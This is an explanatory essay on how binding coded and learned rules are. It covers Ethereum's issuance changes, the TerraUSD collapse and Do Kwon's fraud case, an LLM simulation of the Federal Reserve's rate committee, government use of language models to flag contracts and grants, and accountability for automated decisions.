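Ethereum, the second-largest blockchain, started in 2015 without a cap on its money supply, and its users have changed its rules many times. The most disputed change followed a theft in June 2016, when an attacker took about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the network. The mistake was in the fund's code, and Ethereum itself had worked correctly, unlike Bitcoin in 2010. Most users nevertheless installed software in July that moved the money to where investors could reclaim it. A minority refused to alter the record and kept the original branch, now called Ethereum Classic. In December 2017 that group changed its currency's supply by adopting a schedule of shrinking rewards.

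Four changes have reduced the number of new ether coins or offset them by destroying old ones.

| Date | Change | Who earned less |
|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | Reward per block cut from 5 ether to 3 | Miners |
| February 2019 | Reward per block cut from 3 ether to 2 | Miners |
| August 2021 | Software destroys the basic part of each transaction fee | Miners |
| September 2022 | Staking replaces mining, and new coins per day fall by almost 90 percent | Miners, who lost all of this income |

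Under staking, owners lock up coins as a deposit so they can check blocks and earn rewards, and they lose part of the deposit if they cheat.

No law or formal vote decided any of this. Teams that write Ethereum's software discuss proposals in open calls and include those that meet little resistance. The people who run nodes then decide whether to install the new software. The Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that pays for much of the research, also has influence. For Hegotá, the upgrade after next, the Foundation's protocol team ranked 62 proposals and marked 28 as declined, according to The Block's *Ethereum aims for quantum-safe L1 by 2029 as Hegotá upgrade takes form* (2026).

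Ethereum's early developers also included a "difficulty bomb", code that would make mining slower and slower until the network nearly stopped. People had to install new software every so often to postpone it, and developers attached the reward cuts of 2017 and 2019 to two of these postponements. Before 2022, Ethereum users therefore could not ignore every proposal indefinitely and keep a working currency, as Bitcoin users can.

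#### The cut that stalled

Since the move to staking, a formula has set the number of new coins:

new ether per year = about 166 × √(ether staked)

With 40 million ether staked, this gives about 1.05 million new coins a year, or 0.9 percent of the supply. Issuance depends on how much ether owners decide to stake. About a third of the supply is now staked, a record share.

In August 2026 six researchers proposed destroying a growing share of staking rewards as more ether was staked, reaching 100 percent once about half of all ether was staked. At the current level of staking, rewards would fall from 2.6 to about 1.2 percent a year. The researchers argued that beyond a certain point extra staking makes the network less secure, and that waiting would make a correction more disruptive. A similar proposal in 2024 had failed, as CVJ.CH's *Ethereum-Forscher wollen Staking-Rewards schrittweise verbrennen*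 notes.

The head of SharpLink, which owns a large amount of ether, and the founder of the lending service Aave opposed the plan. On 1 October the researchers withdrew it from the Hegotá upgrade. They accepted the objection that planning an upgrade "was not the right venue to settle an issuance policy change", according to The Block's *Ethereum staking reward burn proposal EIP-8363 pulled from Hegota upgrade* (2026). They have scheduled forums and workshops until April 2027. Lido, which stakes ether for its customers, has offered to help steer the process.

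All four successful changes cut the pay of miners, whom the developers already planned to replace, while the failed proposal would have cut the pay of ether owners who check the network's blocks. Five cases are too few to prove that this difference decided the outcomes. Central banks face no comparable problem, since the FOMC does not need savers' consent to lower the interest rate.

Holders of a blockchain's currency can also make such decisions by formal vote. In November 2026 holders of the NEAR currency approved a proposal to lower the limit on its annual supply growth from 2.5 to 1.6 percent. The limit will fall by about 0.04 percentage points a month for 24 months. A security council must still review the result, a 90-day waiting period follows, and the operators who check blocks must install the change, according to The Block's *NEAR governance approves proposal to cut token issuance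 ceiling to 1.6%* (2026). A change in October 2025 had already halved the limit from 5 percent.

### TerraUSD's promise of one dollar

Bitcoin and Ethereum control the number of coins and let the price move. TerraUSD, launched in 2020 by Terraform Labs, was meant to always be worth one dollar while the number of coins changed. Terraform kept no dollars in reserve to back it. Instead, the software let users swap one TerraUSD for one dollar's worth of a second coin, LUNA, whose price could move, or swap one dollar's worth of LUNA for one TerraUSD.

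Suppose TerraUSD falls to 98 cents while LUNA costs $80.

1. A trader buys 1 million TerraUSD for $980,000.
2. The software destroys ("burns") them and creates ("mints") $1 million worth of LUNA, which is 12,500 coins.
3. The trader sells the LUNA for $1 million and makes $20,000, minus fees.
4. The purchases and the smaller supply push TerraUSD back towards one dollar.

If TerraUSD rises to $1.02, the trader instead buys 12,500 LUNA for $1 million, swaps them for 1 million TerraUSD and sells those for $1.02 million. The supply of TerraUSD grows and its price falls.

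The weakness is in the second step. If LUNA has fallen to $1, the same swap creates 1 million new LUNA, and at 10 cents it creates 10 million. Traders sell the new LUNA, which lowers the price further, so the next swap creates even more. Once all LUNA is worth less than all TerraUSD, the software can no longer give every holder a dollar's worth of LUNA for each TerraUSD.

#### Who set the numbers

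People at Terraform or voting on its blockchain chose many of the figures this mechanism depended on. One was a limit on low-fee swaps, above which fees rose. It guarded against traders who might briefly push down LUNA's price and swap at the false price. *Anatomy of a Run*, a study of the blockchain's records by Liu, Makarov and Schoar, reports that the limit started at $400,000 a day and rose to $20 million in February 2021, then to $135 million, and to $293 million in February 2022. A low limit blocked manipulators, but also the traders who were supposed to restore TerraUSD's price.

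Liu and colleagues found that 26 addresses accounted for 90 percent of the LUNA swapped for TerraUSD, and Terraform controlled all but two of them. Most new TerraUSD therefore did not come from traders responding to a price above one dollar. In November 2021 voters passed two proposals by Do Kwon, Terraform's co-founder, to swap 88.7 million LUNA from a common fund for TerraUSD. The swaps raised the supply of TerraUSD from about 2.5 billion to 6.5 billion coins within days.

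Demand came largely from Anchor, a savings service on the same blockchain that paid almost 20 percent interest when similar services paid 2 or 3 percent. Its borrowers paid too little to cover this, so Terraform made up the difference, which reached $6 million a day by April 2022. The holders of Anchor's token could vote to lower the rate, but they earned more when deposits were high. They approved a gradual reduction that started only on 1 May, six days before the run began.

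#### The secret rescue of 2021

TerraUSD had already failed once, in May 2021, when it fell below 92 cents and LUNA lost about three quarters of its peak value within days. The software could handle only about $20 million of swaps before the fees made them unprofitable. According to the indictment in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Do Hyeong Kwon* (2025), Kwon secretly and orally agreed with a trading firm that it would buy TerraUSD until the price recovered. The firm allowed its traders to spend up to $100 million, and during one half-hour on 23 May it made more than 90 percent of the purchases on one major market.

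In return, Kwon let the firm, Tai Mo Shan, receive LUNA sooner than their contract allowed, at about 40 cents a coin. Tai Mo Shan, a subsidiary of Jump Trading, later made over $1 billion, mostly by selling LUNA. In 2024 it paid a $123 million penalty without admitting or denying the regulator's findings, as The Block's *SEC fines Jump Trading subsidiary $123 million for propping up TerraUSD stablecoin* (2024) reports.

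Kwon credited the software with the recovery, saying in March 2022 that it "automatically self-heals". An internal Terraform manual from 2021 credited the trading firm with saving the company. The firm's intervention was an override as deliberate as the Federal Reserve's emergency rate cuts of March 2020, but the Fed announced its cuts the same day. Investors who believed that a formula had survived a severe test put more money in. TerraUSD grew from about $2 billion to $18 billion in a year, far too large for $100 million to rescue.

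Kwon also set up a reserve, the Luna Foundation Guard, which eventually held about 80,000 bitcoin. He told the public that an independent council of experts governed it. Prosecutors alleged that he controlled it himself, that he moved about $450 million from it to Anchor, and that nobody on the council voted on the spending of at least 28,000 bitcoin during the crash.

#### Six days in May

On 7 May 2022 two large holders withdrew 375 million TerraUSD from Anchor, and others followed. Terraform bought TerraUSD to support the price, but traders could see on the public blockchain that Terraform had far less money than they might withdraw. Late on 9 May the total value of LUNA fell to that of TerraUSD, withdrawals sped up, and TerraUSD's price dropped to 75 cents.

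By 11 May TerraUSD had fallen to 29 cents. Kwon then backed a proposal to raise the daily swap limit from $293 million to about $1.2 billion (Locke, 2022, *Terra’s Luna cryptocurrency is down 87% in one day*). More swaps created more LUNA, and the number of coins rose from about 350 million on 9 May to nearly 34 billion. LUNA's price fell to two cents, according to The Defiant's *Terra Temporarily Halts Blockchain To Prevent Governance Attack*.

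LUNA also gave its holders votes, and at a price of two cents, a hostile buyer could have acquired enough of them to take over the blockchain. The operators therefore stopped the blockchain. Forkast reported that they restarted it after more than an hour and a half, then stopped it again about eight hours later. Nobody could move money on it while it was stopped.

Liu and colleagues found no sign that a single attacker had caused the crash. Richer and more experienced investors left first and lost much less, while some smaller ones bought more, hoping for a recovery. Although the records were public, few people could interpret them in time.

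Within a week Kwon proposed to abandon TerraUSD and start a new blockchain. On 20 May, after many people had voted, he changed how many new coins each group would receive. Figment, a company with 1.5 percent of the votes, objected that a proposal should not be a "living document" during a vote, according to Fortune (2022), but the plan passed.

#### The criminal case

Police in Montenegro arrested Kwon in March 2023 for travelling on a forged passport. In a civil case the following year, a New York jury found that he and Terraform had misled investors, including by claiming that an algorithm held TerraUSD at one dollar (Fortune, 2025). Montenegro extradited him to the United States on 31 December 2024. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and conspiracy in August 2025, and on 11 December a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison. He also had to forfeit more than $19 million, while losses exceeded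 $40 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Crypto-Enabled Fraudster Sentenced For Orchestrating $40 Billion Fraud*. Investors are still suing Jump Trading, which must face most of their claims, according to Law360's *Jump Trading Must Face Terraform Stablecoin Fraud Claims*.

### Does code bind anyone?

These cases support two readings. One is that a software rule lasts only while people choose to keep it. Bitcoin's users erased 184 billion coins that their code had allowed, Ethereum's users reversed a theft, and Terraform's staff worked around their formula whenever it failed. The other is that a rule can be so hard to change that it binds people in practice, much as the delay that Kydland and Prescott wanted would have bound a central bank. Miners with most of Bitcoin's computing power could not double its block size, and six prominent researchers failed in their first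 attempt to change Ethereum's rewards.

I think the second reading is right about Bitcoin's cap, but that has little to do with the cap being written in code, since Terraform ran on code too. Changing Bitcoin's cap requires the consent of thousands of people who would lose by it and who can refuse by doing nothing, whereas one company could change most of what mattered at Terraform. An outsider can therefore judge how firmly a rule binds by asking how many people would have to agree to break it and what happens if they ignore the request.

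Bitcoin's supply currently grows by about 0.8 percent a year and Ethereum's by about 0.9 percent, before counting the fees that Ethereum destroys. The withdrawn proposal would have cut Ethereum's rate to about 0.4 percent, which Bitcoin will reach in 2028 unless a large majority of its users agree to prevent it. Ethereum's supply rules have become stricter with each change, but owners of ether have to guess what the next change will be.

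Making a rule hard to change also makes it hard to repair. Changes to bitcoin's rules are slow, which protects the cap, but many owners could lose their coins if quantum computers arrive early. The hardest test of the cap is also still to come. Miners' spending on computing power makes the record expensive to falsify, and most of their pay comes from new coins. Each halving of that reward weakens the protection unless transaction fees or the price of bitcoin rise enough, and the reward will fall below one coin per block in about 2032. The developer Peter Todd has already argued for a small permanent reward, which would end the cap.

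## When the rule is learned and not written: AI models as decision-makers

An economist can recalculate the Taylor rule, and a lawyer could compare Colorado's benefit rules with the statutes. A language model can't be checked this way because it consists of billions of numbers learned from examples, and none of them corresponds to a rule that someone could remove.

People shape those numbers indirectly. A developer chooses the text from which the model learns to predict the next word. The developer then pays raters to compare pairs of answers, and trains the model to give more answers like those they preferred. An agency picks a version of the model and writes a prompt. Whatever the prompt leaves open depends on the earlier training. If it asks whether a benefit claim is "suspicious" without defining the word, the answer reflects how the writers of the training text used that word and what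 the raters liked, and neither group was thinking about benefit claims. If the developer later replaces that version, the same prompt can produce different decisions even if the agency has changed nothing.

### How much written principles settle

Developers usually give raters written principles, such as preferring the answer that is more helpful or less harmful. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), Maarten Buyl and colleagues examined how much such principles leave to raters' judgment. They took pairs of answers that people had already compared for safety and had a language model judge which answer each principle favoured, one principle at a time.

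Suppose a user asks how to open a locked car without the key. A principle about being helpful favours detailed instructions, and one about not assisting crime favours a refusal. The list doesn't rank the two principles, so the rater has to choose. In other cases no principle favours either answer. Raters have discretion in both situations, as a judge does when statutes conflict or don't cover the case.

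One of their measures, arbitrariness, covers the cases where the rater should have had no discretion. Suppose, for illustration, that in 600 comparisons all the principles that favour either answer favour the same one. If raters pick the other answer in 90 of them, arbitrariness is 15 percent. Another measure records which principle takes priority when two conflict, which reveals a ranking that nobody wrote down.

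The researchers found that raters sometimes went against the principles even when the principles agreed, and that models trained on the ratings applied the principles in their own way. So even if a developer publishes all its principles, the public may not learn how its model will resolve conflicts between them. A language model judged what each principle favoured, so some apparent departures may be that model's misreadings. But developers that train their models on another model's ratings rely on the same kind of judgement.

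### Twelve simulated central bankers

The most detailed test of language models as interest-rate setters copies the FOMC itself. Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026), in *FOMC In Silico*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to play the committee's twelve voting members. For each one they wrote a persona from the member's biography, policy leanings and recent speeches. The persona for Warsh describes an opponent of inflation who nevertheless favours rate cuts because of AI's effect on productivity, "a 'hawk in dove's clothing'". (Hawks tend to want higher rates, and doves lower ones.)

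Each simulated member receives the economic data available at the time, the committee's last statement, news summaries and a report on regional conditions. It is prompted for a recommended rate, at least 200 words of reasoning, three main factors and a confidence score from 0 to 100. The score determines how easily later arguments change its recommendation. For example, two members might both recommend 3.75 percent, one with a margin of uncertainty of 0.10 points and the other with a margin of 0.25. If both then receive an argument for 3.50 percent with a margin of 0.20, the first moves to 3.70 and the second to about 3.60.

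The meeting then follows a script:

1. The chair names the main problem without stating a preferred rate.
2. Members describe the economy in turn, junior members first, and again name no rate.
3. The chair sums up, and each member states a rate.
4. The chair proposes one rate, and may change it if enough members signal discomfort.
5. Members vote. If fewer than half dissent, the proposal passes. Otherwise the rate becomes the median of the members' preferred rates.

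Kazinnik and Sinclair set the threshold for dissent so that simulated members vote against the chair about as often as real members have, in 4 to 8 percent of votes. They therefore built that dissent rate into the simulation.

#### How well it predicts the committee

The simulation covered 218 meetings from February 2000 to June 2026, each starting from the actual previous rate and the actual members. The table compares it with three alternatives. One feeds the same twelve opinions into a mathematical voting model, with no discussion. Errors are in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

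| Method | Average error, all meetings | Rise, cut or no change classified correctly (percent) | Average error, 74 meetings with a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated debate and vote | 8.3 | 90.8 | 12.8 |
| Same opinions, no debate | 7.5 | 93.1 | 13.6 |
| Always predict no change | 12.6 | 66.1 | 37.0 |
| Taylor rule | 39.6 | 28.4 | 35.0 |

Always predicting no change is harder to beat than it sounds, because the committee left its rate alone at 144 of the meetings. At those meetings this method is exactly right, while the simulation was off by about 6 basis points on average. The simulation's advantage comes from the other 74, where it recognised 39 of 40 increases and 29 of 34 cuts. It was worst when the committee acted drastically. On 15 March 2020 it cut the rate to 0.78 percent while the real committee went almost to zero, and in 2022 it raised the rate in half-point steps while the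 real committee took steps of three quarters of a point.

Debate did not improve the forecasts. When Kazinnik and Sinclair removed it altogether, the average error fell slightly, from 8.3 to 8.0. Removing either the chair's opening or the first round of discussion raised dissent by roughly 40 percent. In the simulation, discussion produces agreement, which may be part of what it does in the real committee, but the accuracy of the forecasts comes from the personas and the data.

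GPT-4o may have memorized the committee's decisions, since it could state them correctly for 97 percent of the meetings without any economic data. Kazinnik and Sinclair offer two reasons to think that the simulation does not rely on this memory. Nine of the simulation's ten largest errors came at meetings whose results the model could recall. Its average error was also similar for the 196 meetings before the model's training data end in October 2023 (8.2 basis points) and the 22 meetings after (9.1 basis points).

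The Federal Reserve changed its rate at six of the 22 later meetings, by 1.75 percentage points in total, so a forecast of no change every time would have been off by 8.0 basis points on average, slightly less than the simulation. The simulation did a little better on direction, with 78 percent correct for the 23 meetings from September 2023, against 74 percent for no change. The period is short and was mostly calm, and the simulation gives unrounded rates, which adds a few basis points of error even when it is in effect right. Still, most of its lead over the no-change forecast comes from meetings that GPT-4o could have read about.

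Forecasts made before the decision are the cleanest evidence, but there are few so far. The first version predicted a cut in April 2026 and a rise in June, and the committee did neither. Kazinnik and Sinclair then corrected the program and began publishing each forecast in the week before the meeting. Their July forecast of 3.58 percent fell within the range of 3.50 to 3.75 percent, which the committee left unchanged.

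### What the designers put into the simulation

*FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2025), an October 2025 draft, shows how much a designer's settings can determine. It simulated the July 2025 meeting, when President Trump was publicly attacking Jerome Powell, then the chair. In the run without political pressure, all twelve simulated members agreed on 4.42 percent. The real meeting also kept the range at 4.25 to 4.50 percent, but two governors, Christopher Waller and Michelle Bowman, voted for a cut.

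To add pressure, Kazinnik and Sinclair lowered the rate that the simulated chair proposed and removed the extra weight on the chair's vote. They also gave members who might succeed Powell a larger penalty for high-rate votes than for low-rate votes. They put Waller's chance of the job at 90 percent and Bowman's at 10, and called these figures speculative. In a prompt from that stage of the project, they told members with a good chance of promotion to "consider career implications carefully".

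The simulated Waller then wanted 3.97 percent on average and dissented in 88 percent of runs, but the final rate barely changed, at about 4.38 percent. The designers had decided who would be ambitious and how strongly that would affect the vote, so the simulation can show what follows if Waller cares about promotion, but not whether he does. If they had swapped the two probabilities, Bowman would probably have dissented instead.

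The 2026 version instead has the President demand a rate of 2.625 percent, one percentage point below the current one, and varies how far the chair's proposal moves towards it. If only the chair is under pressure, the other members vote the proposal down, and the rate ends at 3.80 percent, against 3.81 with no pressure. If the President makes the demand publicly, so that every member knows of it, the final rate falls by about 10 basis points. A public demand for a rise of one percentage point raises it by about as much.

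The first result depends on step 5 of the script, which replaces a defeated proposal with the median of the members' preferences, in this case 3.80 percent. If a defeat instead left the rate unchanged at 3.625 percent, a chair who wanted to please the President could keep it there by proposing something the others were sure to reject, and would gain more than the public campaign did. The protection against a captured chair comes from this one line of the program, and anyone running a real committee this way would have to decide whether to keep it.

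### Whose judgement the copy contains

The largest effect in the simulation comes from who sits on the committee. Kazinnik and Sinclair invented a scenario in which unemployment climbs from 4.3 to 5.4 percent while core inflation stays above 3 percent. They ran the same data through three committees, changing four of the twelve members.

| Committee | Rate after four meetings (percent) |
|---|---|
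| Actual members of mid-2026 | 2.96 |
| Four replaced by past hawks | 4.06 |
| Four replaced by past doves | 2.38 |

The gap of 1.68 points between the last two is worth $16,800 a year on a $1 million loan. Changing the committee's official goal had a much smaller effect. When the researchers reran the inflation surge of 2021 and 2022 with instructions to care about inflation alone, the rate was about 6 basis points higher per meeting. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because the differences in the slump built up over four meetings. But even at the first of those meetings, the added hawks wanted a rate 37 basis points higher than the added doves did. If a real system behaved like this, a legislature that set the goal by law and let a contractor choose the personas would be leaving the more important decision to the contractor.

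*What Would Greenspan or Volcker Say Today?* (Foster, 2026) describes a tool that makes the choice of persona explicit. Mickey Fortune, a business student at the University of Virginia, used Anthropic's Claude to build the "FOMC Oracle", which imitates seven past Federal Reserve chairs using transcripts of their meetings. A user can ask how Paul Volcker, who raised rates drastically to end the inflation of the 1970s, would respond to present conditions, and then ask the same question of Arthur Burns, who was chair for much of that decade. A user who wanted a higher rate could choose to ask Volcker.

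Copying the past does remove some discretion. A copy of the committee cannot decide at its next meeting to abandon its habits for the sake of a popular boom, which is the temptation Kydland and Prescott worried about. Researchers can also run it repeatedly on the same data, with one thing changed, to find out what it responds to, which no real committee would agree to. But the copy still applies the judgement of particular people at a particular time. The Federal Reserve waits more than five years to publish its transcripts, so those the Oracle uses end in 2020, before the worst inflation in four decades. A committee that lived through that inflation may have changed its mind about how fast to act, and a copy made from the transcripts would not reflect that change.

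A stored judgement is also harder to question than a written one. Anyone can see a weight of 0.5 on inflation and dispute it. In the simulation, the persona, the data, the discussion and GPT-4o's training all affect the rate, and the 200 words of reasoning may not describe what produced it.

### The proposal for an algorithmic Fed

Mallaby's essay calling for Milton appeared on 26 November 2026 under the headline "Price Stability. Max Employment. Leave It to the Bots." In the passage that Fitzgerald quotes, Mallaby argues that advances in AI have finally made an algorithmic Federal Reserve possible. Fitzgerald has adopted the name Milton.

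The name fits awkwardly because Friedman distrusted fine-tuning, while an AI system that responds to every new figure rests on the belief that enough data and computing power can make fine-tuning work.

Mint's *How AI could improve economic policymaking* had made the case for that belief in June. Inflation figures arrive weeks late and statisticians revise employment figures months afterwards, so central banks sometimes act too late. A system that read the economy faster and more accurately would make better decisions. Orphanides found that data revisions could change the Taylor rule's result by more than a point, which suggests that the gains could be large.

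Adam Posen, who heads the Peterson Institute for International Economics and once helped set interest rates at the Bank of England, doubts that information is the obstacle. In *Central Banks in a Bind*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast published on 1 October, eight weeks before the essay, he told Mallaby that the Federal Reserve was far behind on inflation and didn't need much more information to see it. He thought rates should be three quarters of a point higher by April 2027, but he didn't mind if the committee waited until December to avoid looking panicked or raising rates just before the midterm elections.

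If he is right about the delay, a better forecast would not have prevented it, but a system that acted on its own results might have. Automation would then be useful more because it doesn't hesitate than because it is intelligent, and the plain Taylor rule, which gave a rate of about 6 percent in July, would have worked as well. His remarks on timing show what such a system would lose unless someone wrote it in. Somebody would have to decide in advance whether an approaching election is a reason to wait.

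Another objection is that forecasting may improve only so far. AI systems have lately solved famous problems in mathematics, and Mint's *AI helped crack a 167 year-old math hypothesis* explains why that success may not carry over to forecasting. Its example is the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that was proved with Claude's help in November. Prime numbers stay the same whatever anyone predicts about them, but households and firms react to forecasts. If a central bank warns that inflation will last, bond yields may rise before the bank acts.

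People change their behaviour when policy changes. Suppose a central bank begins to raise rates after every jump in food prices. Once firms learn this, they change their prices and borrowing in advance, so a model fitted to their earlier behaviour mispredicts the effects of the new policy. This is the Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas. The problem is especially serious for Milton, because every record it could learn from comes from an economy in which people set the rate. An AI system can try to allow for such reactions, but it then has to predict what people will learn about it, and some of them will be using AI models to predict its next move.

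About ten days before the essay, the Cato Institute, which favours rules, raised a different worry, that the Federal Reserve's interest in AI will give officials more discretion because estimates of AI's effects differ so widely. The same worry applies to AI forecasts, because a central bank with five models can choose the forecast it prefers.

### What central banks do with AI now

No central bank has handed its decisions to a model. The European Central Bank has gone furthest in using a model to prepare decisions. Since the end of 2022, its staff have run a machine-learning model of inflation for the Governing Council, updating it several times a quarter (Cingari, 2026, *How AI is forcing central banks to rethink inflation and rates*). The model uses about 60 indicators of costs, expected inflation, economic activity and financial conditions.

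The ECB calls the method a quantile regression forest. The computer builds many decision trees, each of which sorts past periods into groups by questions such as whether wages were growing faster than 3 percent. It then finds the past periods that fall into the same groups as the present one and bases its forecast on the inflation that followed them. If inflation rose to between 2 and 3 percent after most of those periods but to 5 percent after a few, the forecast is a little above 2.5 percent, with a small risk of much higher inflation. Nobody writes down how wages affect prices. The designers choose the 60 indicators and the years of history, so the model can only predict dangers that resemble something in those years.

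RTÉ's *ECB's AI model shows inflation falling faster than expected* reported that when the ECB first discussed the model's forecasts in public, in February 2024, they showed inflation falling faster than the official projections did, though with much uncertainty. In the second and fourth quarters of 2025, the model instead indicated that core inflation might exceed the official projections, and core inflation did exceed them, by about 0.2 percentage points. Under the Taylor rule, a difference of that size would move the interest rate by 0.3 percentage points. These are only two quarters, and the bank's own economists selected them, so they are weak evidence that the model forecasts better than the staff. When the model and the staff disagree, the Governing Council still decides which forecast to believe.

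Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, uses AI to analyse documents and has a model called MILA that evaluates public statements by the euro area's central banks. Cingari describes the Federal Reserve's use of AI as less practical so far, and its chair, Warsh, has mostly discussed what AI might do later. In Bangkok on 16 October 2026, he said AI would "fundamentally change the conduct of monetary policy" by improving forecasts (24/7 Wall St., *Warsh says AI will fundamentally change how monetary policy is made*, 2026). He said the Fed's economists currently "torture data with old-fashioned models" to find the underlying trend in inflation. The change he described would affect the inputs to the decision, and the committee would still vote.

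Warsh was less confident about what AI would do to the economy. On the same trip, he called the surge in AI spending a "shock" that was raising demand before it raised supply, according to ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026). At a conference in San Francisco on 16 November, he presented scenarios in which AI displaced workers or disappointed investors, and stressed that they were illustrations. "We can't know the future and ought not to pretend otherwise," he said, Mint reported.

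Rugaber (2026), in *Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*, noted that Warsh's speech did not mention inflation, although many of his colleagues blame data centre construction for faster price rises. Committee members see the same figures and disagree about what they mean. A model would have to take a position somewhere between theirs, and that position would depend partly on whose speeches and forecasts it had learned from.

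### Contracts and grants

Government offices have already let language models sort cases, with far less testing than the simulated FOMC received. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, looked for contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer on the team, wrote a program that used a language model to mark each contract as "munchable" or not. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the code and published an analysis in June 2025.

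The prompt protected direct patient care and consultants whom the department could not replace with its own staff. It marked services for cancellation if they were several steps removed from veterans' care, if employees could easily take them over, or if they were related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). These instructions leave most of the judgement to the model. A contract to maintain a laboratory machine may be one step from patient care or three, depending on how one counts. Whether employees could take over the work depends on who works at the hospital, which isn't in the contract.

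The program also gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, roughly 1,700 words, so any explanation of the work's purpose on later pages had no effect on the result. The model valued more than 1,000 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth about $35,000. It marked over 2,000 contracts as "munchable."

The department said that its staff reviewed contracts before cancelling them. ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of the listed contracts, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. Lavingia acknowledged that the program made mistakes. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. He had designed the output as advice, but officials hurrying to find savings can easily treat a list of 2,000 contracts as the decision.

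In the spring of 2025, members of the same team went through the grants of the National Endowment for the Humanities, which pays for research, museums and documentary films. Court documents later revealed that they had pasted short project descriptions into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" They asked for a yes or no and an explanation, all in fewer than 120 characters, or about 20 words, and did not define DEI.

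The words "at all" set the threshold about as low as it can go, and almost any project about people has at least a faint connection to DEI. ChatGPT answered yes for a museum's new heating and cooling system, on the grounds that better preservation would help the museum reach diverse audiences, and for a film about Jewish women whom the Nazis used as slave labour. The prompt "Is the main purpose of this project to promote DEI?" would have produced a much shorter list from the same model. An agency that published such a change as a regulation would have had to invite comments on it.

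The government cancelled more than 1,400 of the endowment's grants, worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations and the Authors Guild sued. In July 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon found that the writers would probably succeed in showing that the government had cancelled their grants because of the viewpoints it saw in them, which the First Amendment forbids. In May 2026 she ruled the mass cancellation unconstitutional.

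## Who answers for the choices

The scholars could sue because a government agency had cancelled their humanities grants, and the court documents revealed the question that staff had typed into ChatGPT. Many people harmed by automated decisions never learn that much. Mark Bovens, who co-wrote the study of the Dutch student grants office, defined accountability in 2007 as a relationship in which someone has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a parliament or a court, that can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. Holding anyone to account in this way is difficult if a dozen people shaped the result and nobody recorded who chose what.

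### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that each can truthfully say the harm would not have happened without the others. Automation adds more people and spreads their choices over years. By the time a system refuses someone a benefit, the minister who set its goal may have left office, and the caseworker who sends the letter may never have seen the rule it applied.

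An agency that relies on a contractor's algorithm can be unable to explain its own decisions. Houston's school district scored its teachers with a statistical model of how much their pupils' test results had improved, and used low scores as grounds for dismissal. The model belonged to a private company, SAS, which kept the code secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could check a score. The district also said it could not correct a mistake in one teacher's score, because rerunning the analysis would be expensive and might change everyone else's. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' claim of unfair treatment go to trial, and the district settled by agreeing not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

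People often blame whoever handled the case last. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology by shifting blame onto the nearest human operator.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but no instrument in the control room showed the water level directly. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later the Los Angeles Times reported that the accident was mainly due to human error. But managers had known for weeks about the clogged filters that started the trouble, and engineers had designed the misleading controls. Elish accepts that the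 operators made the accident worse, but she objects that people with more control over the system received less of the blame.

Elish argues from a few famous accidents, which can't show how common the pattern is, but the outcome of the case that opens her article fits it. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

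Officials can also blame the machine, as Boris Johnson did when he blamed a "mutant algorithm" after the A-level results. This protects the people who set the goal, whereas the system's designers benefit when the operator is blamed. A caseworker who approves 240 refusals in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each, and can easily be blamed for an error that someone else built into the system.

### What a central banker can be asked

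The chair of the Federal Reserve testifies to Congress twice a year. The FOMC publishes each member's vote on the day of the decision, the minutes three weeks later and full transcripts after more than five years. In Britain, the governor of the Bank of England must write a public letter to the finance minister if inflation misses its target by more than a percentage point. The president of the European Central Bank (ECB) regularly answers questions from a committee of the European Parliament, but the ECB does not publish individual votes.

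Central bankers are held to account more by having to explain their decisions than by facing consequences for them, because voters cannot remove them. Solowey cites the legal scholar Peter Conti-Brown, who argued in 2015 that even the way some FOMC members get their jobs is unconstitutional. Five of the twelve votes belong to presidents of regional Reserve Banks, whom the US president does not appoint.

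An algorithm would be harder to hold to account in this way. Nobody can question the Taylor rule about its weight of 0.5 or refuse to reappoint it. A language model could answer a senator's questions fluently, but, as with the simulated FOMC, its answers might not describe what produced the interest rate.

The question of who is accountable also arises when people still vote. Mustacchi (2026), in *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*, argues that the distinction between supporting a decision and making one is less reassuring than it seems, because a system that influences which risks a bank considers also influences its reasoning. Whenever AI plays a material part in an analysis, she wants central banks to be able to reconstruct what the system produced, who reviewed it, what limitations they found, whether anyone questioned or overruled it, and who took responsibility for using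 it.

For the ECB's inflation model, such a record would show who compared the model's forecast with the official projections and why the bank relied on one over the other. Mustacchi does not ask banks to publish every output, so a parliament would need the right to request the record. Records can also change what people are willing to say. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that FOMC members voiced less disagreement with the chair in meetings after learning in 1993 that the Fed would publish their transcripts.

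#### Six criteria

Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, proposed six criteria for deciding which tasks suit AI. They rated routine forecasting and severe market turmoil, among other tasks, but not setting interest rates. The last column below applies their criteria to that decision.

| Criterion | Routine forecasting | Severe market turmoil | Setting interest rates |
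|---|---|---|---|
| Data to learn from | Ample | Rare | Limited: about eight decisions a year |
| How much the rules change | Very little | Fully | Partly: the FOMC reviews its goals every January |
| Objectives | Mostly clear | Complex | Clear for inflation, vague for jobs |
| Who has authority | One official | Several bodies | One committee |
| Responsibility | Clear | Often unclear | Clear while people vote |
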